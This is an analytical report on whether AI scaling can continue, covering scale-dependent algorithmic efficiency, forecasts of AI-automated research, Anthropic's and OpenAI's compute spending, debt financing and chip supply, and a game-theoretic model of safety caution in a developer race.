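With p/q = 0.75, using 10,000 times as much compute makes the saving ten times larger. A researcher who compared each year's models with the old method would see efficiency keep rising, even if no one had developed a new algorithm since the first. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes this as mistaking the continued benefits of one algorithm for a series of new ones.

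The 352-fold figure extrapolates far beyond the experiments, whose largest model had only 29 million parameters. The two changes still accounted for most of the gain when Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the exponents by 25% either way, but the exact multipliers are sensitive to the assumptions. The study stops in 2023, before developers put much compute into RL, so it doesn't show whether the methods behind GPT-5 depend on scale in the same way.

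Cunningham and colleagues accept that past gains were larger at large scale, but suggest this may be because employers kept paying for huge training runs, so researchers found methods that suited them. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have a reason to look for methods that suit the chips they had, and might find them. No data can rule this out, because the field has not had a long period of flat compute.

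Scale dependence would also make it harder for small laboratories to tell good ideas from bad ones, since a method that works well only in a large run looks mediocre in a small test.

### What slower compute growth would do

METR measures progress by *time horizon*, the length of software task, in the time a skilled person would need, that an AI system completes half the time. From 2019 to 2025 it doubled about every seven months while compute grew exponentially. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, modelled what would happen if compute grew more slowly. In their model the time horizon depends on effective compute, and efficiency improves at the rate

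dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

E is the compute available for experiments, λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how quickly ideas become harder to find. When E grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. Both parts of effective compute then grow at rates proportional to the growth rate of compute, so halving that rate also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. Extending the time horizon from one working day to one working month (about 167 hours) takes 4.4 doublings, or 31 months at the historical pace. It would take 61 months if compute grew at half its former rate.

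Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI that succeeds at one-month tasks 50% of the time would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and the delay for an 80% success rate would be seven years. As a check, they compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the method stays the same and only compute changes. The time horizon rose with compute roughly as the theory requires, though it flattened somewhat at the top.

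The long delays come mostly from assuming that nothing can make up for missing experiments, since the equation leaves out researchers, both human and artificial. The paper states that this assumption excludes a software-only singularity. Recent history does not fit the strict version of the assumption. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, notes that the doubling time fell to about 3.5 months in 2024 and 2025, even though compute did not grow any faster. After two years at that pace, the time horizon is about ten times longer than it would have been under the old trend. The post attributes the change to new methods such as large-scale RL, but still forecasts a slowdown in 2026–27.

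### AI systems as researchers

Developers already use inference compute to do some of their research work, and they want agents to propose changes, run the experiments and interpret the results themselves. The agents' discoveries raise efficiency, and the next models are more capable and therefore better at research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

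For this loop to keep speeding up without more chips or staff, each improvement must lead to a larger one. Cunningham and colleagues express the condition as a product:

r · u · s > 1

The first term, r, is the percentage gain in efficiency from 1% more research effort, which they estimate at about 1. The second, u, is the proportional increase in research effort when models gain one point on Epoch AI's capability index. The third, s, is the number of points models gain when efficiency grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), which they estimate at 6.5. So u must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point must make research at least 15% more productive.

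Their rough estimate falls short. Anthropic's staff said that Claude Mythos Preview multiplied their output by four, and Anthropic's models had gained about 16 points since its coding agent came out. That works out to a 9% gain in output per point, since the sixteenth root of four is 1.09. The fourfold figure is probably too high, and Anthropic itself thinks so, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. In a survey by METR (2026), technical workers reported that AI tools made them three times as fast but multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2. A twofold gain would mean just 4% per point. But the 9% is an average over a period in which early agents helped little and later ones helped a great deal, so the most recent points may be worth well over that.

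The time experiments take is the main reason to expect the loop of AI speeding up AI research to stall. Suppose a project takes ten days, four for thinking and programming and six for waiting while chips run the experiments. Even infinitely fast AI researchers would still need six days, so the project would go only 1.67 times as fast. AI agents may also run out of easy improvements. If the code that runs a chip already achieves half the theoretical maximum speed, agents can at most double its speed.

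People who expect fast progress reply that better researchers need fewer experiments because they choose better ones. When Anthropic compared its models' decisions about research with those of human researchers, Mythos Preview's decisions were better 64% of the time, up from 50% for the 2025 models. Experiments also need less compute as efficiency improves, so if efficiency triples, the same chips can train three times as many test models to a given standard.

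Both replies are strongest when small experiments predict the results of large ones. If the best ideas show their value only at scale, as Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest, even a large number of AI researchers would still have to wait their turn on the biggest cluster to test them.

### The evidence from inside Anthropic

The best evidence on whether the loop has started is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. It estimated that Anthropic's scores on its capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous 19 months, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). It guessed that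 AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

The estimate is uncertain. Other reasonable analyses of the scores give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR also says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the 80% figure.

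Five days later the AI Futures Project drastically shortened its forecasts. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had reported almost no change. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated from METR's figures that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold (1 plus 80% of 0.9). Even the group's most aggressive forecast in August had given less than a 4% chance of that speedup by November.

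All the forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. By this they mean AI so good that a company would rather keep it and lose all its human researchers than have the world's best researchers and no AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They tried several methods of dating the superhuman researcher:

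| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 (median) |

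The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it seems because they share much of their data. Several start from METR's estimate, and much of the remaining data comes from Anthropic and covers a short period. Lifland and colleagues published in a hurry and warned of possible modelling errors, though they doubted that any would overturn the main conclusion.

The 1.7 figure is also hard to reconcile with what Anthropic's staff reported. Researchers' pay has made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If labour contributes to research in that proportion, quadrupling it raises research effort by the cube root of four, or about 1.6-fold. If half of all progress comes from ideas, overall progress then speeds up only about 1.3-fold. METR's lower estimate of 1.4, with 80% of the acceleration due to AI, gives almost the same number. For 1.7 to be right, the newest models must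 multiply researchers' labour by far more than four, or experiments must limit research much less than their cost suggests. Either is possible, but a speed-up of 1.3 would make 2027 look considerably less likely.

Even the higher figure would not show that the loop can sustain itself, because Anthropic was adding compute and staff the whole time.

### What this means for buyers of chips

If efficiency triples every year at any scale, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute can match the leader's present model in 2.1 years without buying more chips, and sooner if it copies the leader. Cunningham and colleagues cite a rate of only 1.5 times a year for small training runs. At that rate, the developer would need 5.7 years.

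If the best ideas depend on scale, the largest buyers of compute also lead in ideas. They can afford the experiments that show which methods work, and they have the large training runs where those methods help most. Slower growth in compute would then slow new ideas too, and counting efficiency as a separate source of progress, as is usual, would make future progress look more secure than it is.

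If ideas work at any scale, ten times as much compute gives a developer a head start of about two years, which may not be long enough to repay the investment. The chips would be worth more if AI agents became good enough to automate research, because a developer that already owned many chips could use them all for research at once.

The evidence that progress depends on scale is strongest for pretraining up to 2023. Since then, post-training gains have come faster than growth in compute can explain. But developers found those gains while using most of their research compute for experiments, and outsiders don't know how many of those experiments the gains required.

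## Whether chips, power and money can keep growing

Somebody has to pay for those experiments and the bigger training runs that follow them. Even if more compute keeps improving models as scaling's defenders expect, scaling could stop because no developer can afford the next tenfold increase.

The doubt about whether spending can keep growing is hard to dismiss because it applies even if every technical claim behind the bet is true. Chips get cheaper far more slowly than training compute grows, so spending has to rise several-fold every year. The money comes either from customers or from investors and lenders who expect customers to repay them later. Customers can increase their spending that fast only while AI is a small part of the economy, unless AI makes the whole economy grow far faster than it ever has. Few people dispute this arithmetic, so they mostly disagree about when spending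 will reach the limit.

A slowdown in compute growth could also lead to a further slowdown. If compute grows more slowly, models improve more slowly, so customers have less reason to spend more and lenders have less reason to pay for the next data centre.

### What developers spend and what they have promised

Compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold a year at OpenAI, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of close to $40 billion. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that OpenAI would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

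The contracts are much larger. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has $900.9 billion in obligations, with $451.6 billion due before the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest due between 2031 and 2045. Of the amount due before the end of 2030, Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027 and an average of about $117 billion a year after that.

Some of this may never fall due. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) examines the version of the prospectus that Anthropic filed on 2 November, when the total stood at $895.4 billion. About $213.8 billion of that was subject to a right to terminate or to conditions, such as the supplier raising the money to build. Nearly all of the conditional part falls after September 2027.

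The $70.7 billion Anthropic has promised is also less than the trend would require. If its compute spending kept growing fourfold a year, it would spend about $100 billion over the next four quarters. Amodei said in December 2025 that the company plans around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, which it expects demand to exceed about nine times in ten. If that happens, Anthropic can add short-term rentals. The contracts therefore show that Anthropic expects to keep growing, but it has not yet committed to fourfold growth.

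Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts OpenAI's compute commitments at $750 billion. OpenAI does not plan to go public until 2027, so no prospectus breaks the figure down by year or separates firm orders from conditional ones.

The large cloud companies are doing most of the construction. Their capital spending reached $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, up from $140.6 billion in the previous quarter, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). In April, Axios reported that they were expected to spend nearly $700 billion over the year. This spending has been growing about 70% a year and now takes most of the operating profits of the companies leading the construction. Epoch AI expects total AI capital spending to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, or about 3% of US GDP. Adding the developers' contracts to that total would count much of the money twice, because the cloud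 companies are building partly to fulfil those contracts.

### Revenue, and what the losses mean

Revenue from customers already covers a large part of OpenAI's and Anthropic's costs. Josh You and Lynette Bye's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) adds together the two companies' run rates (recent revenue scaled up to a full year), so that customers who switch between them don't count as growth. The total tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. That is slightly more than the roughly $90 billion a year the two companies now spend on compute.

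You and Bye are unsure whether the growth will last. Coding agents became good enough for serious work around the end of 2025, and the surge may pass once most people who want one have one. Something similar happened after ChatGPT's release, when OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold in 2023 and then only tripled in 2024. Revenue would probably keep rising for a while even if models stopped improving, because many potential customers do not use them yet. Lenders could therefore get their money back even if scaling ended.

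Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter. Revenue rose 47%, after rising 144% in the second, and Cape Fear Advisors calculates that the company added $5.4 billion of quarterly revenue, down from $6.8 billion the quarter before. Compute spending rose 77%, so compute spending per dollar of revenue went from 48 cents to 58 cents. A dollar of compute now supports $1.72 of revenue, so by the break-even rule for ordering chips, an extra dollar of capacity needs a 58% chance of finding a buyer, up from 48% at the second-quarter ratio.

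Published figures for Anthropic's losses differ by a factor of more than 100, because some people quote the operating loss and others the net loss. The table uses the accounts in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) and the original filing, as quoted in Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) and Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026).

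| Period | Revenue | Operating loss | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | $0.7 billion | $80.7 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $0.6 billion | $23.3 billion |

The operating loss is what running the business cost beyond what customers paid. Nearly all of the difference between the two columns comes from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose an investor lends $1 billion and can exchange the loan for shares worth $1 billion. If the shares triple in value, the company must record a $2 billion loss because it now owes something worth $3 billion, even though it has paid out no cash. Anthropic reported enormous net losses because investors thought it was worth much more than before. Mowshowitz considers the notes effectively converted already, and points out that the company had positive cash flow of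 $3.9 billion in the first half.

The same confusion affects the figures for 2025, because $34 billion of the $42 billion Anthropic lost that year was an accounting charge, according to *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026).

Anthropic attributes its third-quarter operating loss mainly to $5.0 billion of compute rented at short notice, which costs significantly more than long-term capacity, and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The short-notice compute is more worrying because Anthropic rented it to keep up with demand. Nolan also notes that lower prices and contractual discounts cost the company about $600 million of revenue between the second and third quarters.

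### How long Anthropic could survive a slump

Cape Fear Advisors projects Anthropic's revenue over the next four quarters under two assumptions. If revenue keeps growing at the third quarter's pace, it will total $193.6 billion, and Anthropic's $70.7 billion of obligations will take up 37% of it. If the growth rate keeps falling as sharply as it did between the second and third quarters, revenue will total $81.7 billion, and the obligations will take up 87%.

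The company could survive the second, slow path for quite a while. It would fall about $12 billion short in the first year. Its costs other than compute and donations are about $23 billion a year. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. In November it sold about 956 million new shares at $83 each (Ortutay 2026, *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83*), raising another $79 billion before fees.

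Suppose revenue then stayed at $84 billion a year while compute obligations rose to their average of $117 billion. The shortfall would be about $56 billion a year, and the remaining money would last nearly four years. This calculation is generous, because banks can withdraw credit in a slump and customers might leave. But it suggests that Anthropic's existing contracts are less likely to bankrupt it quickly than the $900 billion total implies, though it would have to stop scaling long before it ran out of money.

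### Three more years at the same rate

In the table, each company's compute spending keeps growing at its recent rate, and world AI capital spending grows at the cloud companies' rate of 70% a year.

| Year | Anthropic, growing fourfold | OpenAI, growing threefold | World AI capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $40 billion | $50 billion | $1.0 trillion |
| 2027 | $160 billion | $150 billion | $1.7 trillion |
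| 2028 | $640 billion | $450 billion | $2.9 trillion |
| 2029 | $2.56 trillion | $1.35 trillion | $4.9 trillion |

After three years, Anthropic alone would be spending $2.56 trillion a year, more than two and a half times what the whole world now spends on building AI infrastructure. If $1 trillion is 3% of US GDP, that is nearly 8%. If Anthropic still spent 58 cents of each dollar of revenue on compute, it would need revenue of $4.4 trillion a year, or about 13% of present US GDP.

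The comparison with capital spending understates the problem. Developers mostly rent their compute, and one year's rent covers only part of what the equipment cost to buy. At 6% interest, paying $1 a year for five years pays off about $4.20 of equipment. If half of Anthropic's $2.56 trillion went to leasing chips on those terms and the rest to electricity, buildings and suppliers' profits, the chips would have cost $5.4 trillion to buy. That is more than half of everything the world would spend on AI infrastructure from 2027 to 2029, even if capital spending grew 70% a year.

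So fourfold growth for three more years is very unlikely unless AI has transformed the economy by then. One more year of such growth is much easier to imagine. Spending $160 billion would require about $276 billion in revenue, roughly four times the third-quarter rate, and Anthropic's revenue has grown faster than that before.

### Growing by taking a larger share

Developers' compute can grow faster than the world's total for a while because they still use a minority of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest serves other developers, cloud customers and older uses such as ranking adverts. If the two companies' compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, their share grows by a third annually. A share of 20% would become 40% in about two and a half years and more than 80% in five.

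Developers may run out of room to grow sooner. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. If the total stock grew at that rate, two developers that together started with 20% of it and quadrupled their compute every year would need all of it in about 3.4 years, or by the middle of 2029. In practice they would have to slow down earlier, because other buyers would keep some of the chips.

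After that, the leading developers' compute can grow only as fast as the world's chip production. Chip performance per dollar improves by about 49% a year, so quadrupling the amount of compute produced every year would require spending to grow 2.7-fold annually. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, capital spending would reach $7.2 trillion in 2029, more than a fifth of present US GDP. Epoch AI concludes that this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

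AI progress would continue if spending levelled off, because new chips would still add to the existing stock. Suppose the world's stock of AI chips triples in 2026, from the equivalent of 20 million H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip) to 60 million. If spending then stays flat, chips improve at the usual rate and nobody retires old ones, the stock will double in 2027, then grow 1.7-fold in 2028 and 1.6-fold in 2029. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, which ties AI's time horizon to the growth of compute, a lasting drop in compute growth from tripling to doubling each year would slow progress by a little over a third. That would disappoint anyone who borrowed expecting fourfold growth.

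### Who pays if Anthropic stops paying

Before developers reach any of these limits, they have to find money for equipment that costs more than they earn. In November 2025, Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces how outside investors came to lend nearly all of the money.

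The larger part pays for more than a gigawatt of TPUs, AI chips that Google designs with Broadcom. AI XPV Platform, a company that exists only for this transaction, borrows up to $34.5 billion from investors led by funds that the investment firm Apollo manages. It uses the loans to buy racks of the chips, which Anthropic has agreed to lease from it for five years. Anthropic's rent covers the interest and gradually repays the debt. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, so they never have much more at risk than the value of the installed equipment.

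Lenders can choose how much risk to take:

| Group of lenders | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (senior) | $6 billion | US Treasury yield plus 1 point | Yes |
| A2 (senior) | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B (junior) | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. Sale proceeds go first to the senior lenders, and Broadcom covers any shortfall they have, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion. The junior lenders get only the proceeds left after the senior lenders are repaid.

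Suppose Anthropic defaulted with all $34.5 billion outstanding. If the racks sold for $32 billion, the senior lenders would recover everything, Broadcom would pay nothing and the junior lenders would lose $2.5 billion. If the racks sold for $15 billion, Broadcom would owe another $15 billion and the junior lenders would lose all $4.5 billion they had lent. The staged lending and Anthropic's repayments should keep the actual exposure below these figures.

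Broadcom takes this risk because it makes money on the chips. Its guarantee helps to explain why the A2 lenders accept an interest rate 2.75 percentage points lower than the junior lenders do, a difference of $660 million a year on $24 billion. Part of that difference reflects the fact that the A2 lenders are repaid first, so the guarantee itself is worth less than $660 million a year. Investors also lent $4.5 billion without the guarantee, which shows that some will accept Anthropic's own credit.

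The arrangement for the buildings is similar but involves more companies. Five projects have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centres with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity for computing equipment. Fluidstack, a cloud company, rents the buildings from their developers and supplies the capacity to Anthropic, and Google has promised to cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying. At one site, Lake Mariner in New York State, Google also received rights to buy shares in the developer, TeraWulf. The debt there still carries 7.75% interest, probably because lenders worry about construction delays and the limits of Google's promise.

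Broadcom has also agreed to lend to Anthropic more directly, through notes worth up to $42 billion. Anthropic can use them to cover its chip rent, and the 9% interest is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. If Anthropic borrowed the full amount at once and repaid nothing for five years, it would owe about $65 billion. Deferring the interest helps a company that expects its revenue to grow quickly, but leaves it with a larger debt if the growth doesn't come.

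### Why lenders might stop

Epoch AI concludes from Anthropic's building programme that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute. Lenders offered money before revenue surged, so a developer with much higher revenue should be able to borrow more. Anthropic's later share sale supports this conclusion. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78. Within two days, Anthropic and some existing shareholders had sold 980 million at $83, raising $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. Ortutay notes that the sale came amid worries about an AI bubble and the departure of Nvidia's chief executive.

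Success with one gigawatt is weaker evidence about twenty, however. Broadcom, Apollo and the investment firm Blackstone want to use the same arrangement for more than 20 gigawatts of chips by the end of 2028. On the terms of the first deal, 20 gigawatts would require up to $690 billion of debt and up to $580 billion of guarantees. Lenders would then have to judge whether Broadcom could honor those guarantees in a crisis.

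The guarantee is also weakest when lenders are most likely to need it. If Anthropic defaulted because a rival had taken its customers, that rival might buy its chips. But if demand for AI had collapsed everywhere, the used racks would sell for very little, and lenders would be asking Broadcom to pay while it was losing its own chip sales. Google can also tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, so some of that money might not arrive in a bad year.

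Epoch AI's conclusion is about whether developers can borrow now, and lenders could change their minds later. Easy credit can precede a crash and may even make it worse. These risks are a good reason to doubt that borrowing can grow smoothly for as long as the developers' contracts run, though they do not mean money will run out in 2027.

Smaller suppliers may already be having trouble borrowing. Elon Musk wrote in October that debt markets had almost entirely closed to companies with no substantial revenue outside AI data centres. His claim needs some caution, because his company SpaceX competes with those companies to rent chips to developers. But according to Cape Fear Advisors, Anthropic now warns investors that contracted capacity may arrive late, cost more or never arrive if its suppliers can't get finance. One commitment, worth $34.9 billion, ends if the cloud company Lambda fails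 to secure the lease on its building.

The delays could leave Anthropic with a gap in its compute supply. Its two agreements with SpaceX will together cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, and from early 2027 either side can end them with 90 days' notice. Most of the conditional capacity is due after that. If SpaceX withdrew its chips and lenders stopped funding the smaller suppliers, Anthropic could run short of compute despite having plenty of cash.

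### Chips, memory and electricity

For now, the supply of finished chips seems to limit developers more than money does. Epoch AI's Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimate that the number of tokens the world can serve grows three- to fourfold a year, while demand grows about tenfold. Those figures are hard to compare exactly, and customers won't necessarily pay ten times as much for ten times as many tokens. But GPU rental prices also suggest a shortage. By May 2026, the hourly rate had risen about 30% since the start of the year, which would not have happened if chips were standing idle.

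High-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging were the bottlenecks in AI chip production in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. An AI chip needs a processor, stacks of this memory to feed it data, and packaging that joins the two closely enough to work at full speed. Making more processors would therefore not have been enough to end the shortage that year.

Suppliers have since expanded quickly. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the second, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. The newer chips were also more powerful, so the computing power it shipped doubled, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s. That is a tenth of all the AI compute that chip makers had sold by the end of 2025. This shows that a shortage can ease faster than the yearly averages suggest, though one good quarter for one kind of chip does not show that memory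 and packaging are plentiful again.

Existing compute can also do more. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, finds that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew much faster than its raw computing power, which grew 2.6-fold. This helps developers serve customers with fewer chips, leaving more for research.

Electricity is more likely to delay particular data centres than to stop all of them at once. OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, roughly tripling each year. Its computing power grew faster, about fourfold a year, because newer chips do more computation per watt. If capacity kept tripling every year, it would reach 51 gigawatts at the end of 2028, about a tenth of the average output of all US power stations. OpenAI forecasts a capacity in the low double digits of gigawatts for 2027, which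 implies slower growth.

Such a data centre needs a site with a large grid connection, permits and electrical equipment, and other companies already hold many of the best sites. Anthropic and Fluidstack spread their programme over five locations partly to avoid waiting for one company to prepare them all. If memory and packaging keep expanding, powered sites could well become the tighter limit, since a data centre takes about two years to build, while Broadcom has just doubled its shipments in three months.

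Any physical shortage soon becomes a financial problem too. If rental prices rise 30%, a dollar that should have bought 49% more compute after a year of chip improvements buys only about 15% more. Anthropic's third-quarter loss is a small example. The company had the customers and the cash but had to pay extra for chips it had not ordered early enough.

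## How the bet shapes competition between developers

Each leading developer expects more compute to make its models more capable, and knows that its rivals expect the same. A company that runs short of chips has to bid against rivals that want them for the same reason. These expectations affect how many chips developers order, how soon they release their models and how careful they can be without falling behind.

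### Why developers match each other's orders

Suppose two developers compete for customers who will spend $100 billion, and each can order either $20 billion or $40 billion of compute. If their orders are equal, they build equally good models and split the customers. If only one places the large order, its better model wins three-quarters of them. The table uses these made-up figures to show what each developer has left after paying for compute.

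| | Rival orders $20 billion | Rival orders $40 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Order $20 billion | +$30 billion | +$5 billion |
| Order $40 billion | +$35 billion | +$10 billion |

The large order earns more whatever the rival does, so both developers place it and end up with $10 billion each, when they could have had $30 billion each by ordering less. This happens only if they believe in scaling. If extra compute did not produce a better model, the large order would win no customers and the rival would not need to match it. Large orders can also leave both developers better off if the market grows enough. If better models raised total spending to $150 billion, each developer would end up with $35 billion after two large orders, more than the $30 billion from ordering less.

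Developers have to commit to new data centres before they know who is ahead, because a data centre takes about two years to build. Chips are also scarce, so one developer's order can take capacity that another was counting on. Forlini quotes Anthropic's statement that it competes for compute with "some of the world's largest and most well-capitalized technology companies".

Once the chips arrive, the developer has to earn back their cost. Anthropic owes an average of $5.9 billion a month in the year to September 2027. If a new model would raise its revenue by 20%, delaying the release by two months for more testing would cost it about $2.3 billion in sales, at its third-quarter revenue rate.

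A developer that delays releasing its best model can also weaken its next bid for chips. Dylan Patel, who founded the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, explained how in an August 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*. While the developer withholds its best model, competitors catch up with the models it does sell. Its revenue per chip stalls, and it can no longer outbid everyone else so easily.

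### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much caution teams take in such a race. Each team has some capability, *c*, and chooses a level of caution, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Caution slows a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each other team, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

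Take a leader with a capability of 0.8 and a follower with 0.5, who know each other's capabilities and have an enmity of 0.5. If the leader took every precaution, its score would be −0.2. The follower could beat that with caution just below 0.7, which would be worth about 0.7 to it, compared with 0.5 if it let the leader succeed. The leader therefore has to give up some caution, until overtaking is no longer worth the follower's while. This happens at

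s = Δ / e

where Δ is the leader's advantage in capability. Here *s* is 0.3 / 0.5, or 0.6. To win now, the follower would have to cut its own caution to just under 0.3. That is worth no more to it than a 60% chance of the 0.5 it gets from the leader's success. The leader wins, with a 40% chance of disaster.

The race is worth 0.6 to the leader and 0.3 to the follower. Both would do better if the follower could promise not to overtake and the leader promised in return to take every precaution, which would raise the values to 1 and 0.5. A larger lead of 0.5 would let the leader take every precaution without any agreement. But with an enmity of 1, the original lead of 0.3 allows caution of only 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%.

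To get general results, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and μ. A large μ means teams differ a lot in capability compared with what they can gain by skipping precautions. If no team knows any team's capability, even its own, each of the *n* teams chooses a level of caution s = μ / (en). If a team knows only its own capability, *x*, it chooses s = x / (en − e + 1). If every team knows all the capabilities, the leader chooses Δ / e as before. Caution can't exceed 1 in all three cases. The formulas give the following chances of disaster.

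| Teams | μ | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The race is safer when teams are less hostile to each other and when their capabilities differ more. Adding teams usually makes it more dangerous. Surprisingly, the risk also rises when teams know how capable they and their rivals are. A team that knows it is weak has little to lose by taking risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close has to take risks to stay ahead.

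In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought real AI teams were close to the case in their model where no team knows anyone's capabilities, including its own, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Today's developers are much closer to the opposite case, where every team knows the others' capabilities. They publish test scores and loss curves, and Anthropic's prospectus shows rivals roughly how much compute the company will have. But teams in the model can't check how careful the others are, so publishing safety measures could reduce the risk even if publishing capabilities raises it.

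The scaling bet could make developers either more or less cautious. If compute determines capability and some developers have far more of it, the leader can take time for safety work and still stay ahead. If developers all match each other's compute purchases, leads stay small and any developer that slows down for safety is more likely to fall behind.

Other assumptions fit today's industry less well. The model has a single prize, but developers compete again with every release, and a company that loses one round can win the next. You and Bye put Anthropic's annualised revenue at $9 billion at the end of 2025 and a reported $65 billion by the end of July 2026, by which time it had overtaken OpenAI, at just over $40 billion. A single prize would become more realistic if automated research let one company pull permanently ahead. The model also understates the danger by assuming that only the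 winner can cause a disaster, since the second-best developer's AI could also do great harm. Treating all caution as lost speed is too pessimistic, because some safety work produces AI that customers trust more. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), predicts that businesses and governments will be more risk-averse than consumers.

A developer's room for caution depends on how far ahead it is and how much it minds losing. This result is more useful than the percentages, which are not forecasts.

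### Who has the compute

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates, in Nvidia H100 chip equivalents, how much compute five leading developers used at the end of 2025 for research, training and serving customers.

| Developer | Best estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
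| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The ranges overlap so much that the ranking is uncertain, except that OpenAI is ahead of Anthropic and SpaceXAI is probably last. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains why. OpenAI disclosed the electrical power of its data centres, which Epoch AI converted into chips. The Anthropic estimate starts from a memo OpenAI wrote for its investors, so Epoch AI allowed for a larger error. Google owns more AI compute than any other company, but it rents much of it out, and DeepMind's share could be anywhere from a third to two-thirds.

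Together the five used about 6.1 million H100 equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were running worldwide if chips take three months to install, or 12 million if they take six. The five therefore used 38% of the world's AI compute if installation takes three months, and about half if it takes six.

### Dylan Patel's forecast for 2028

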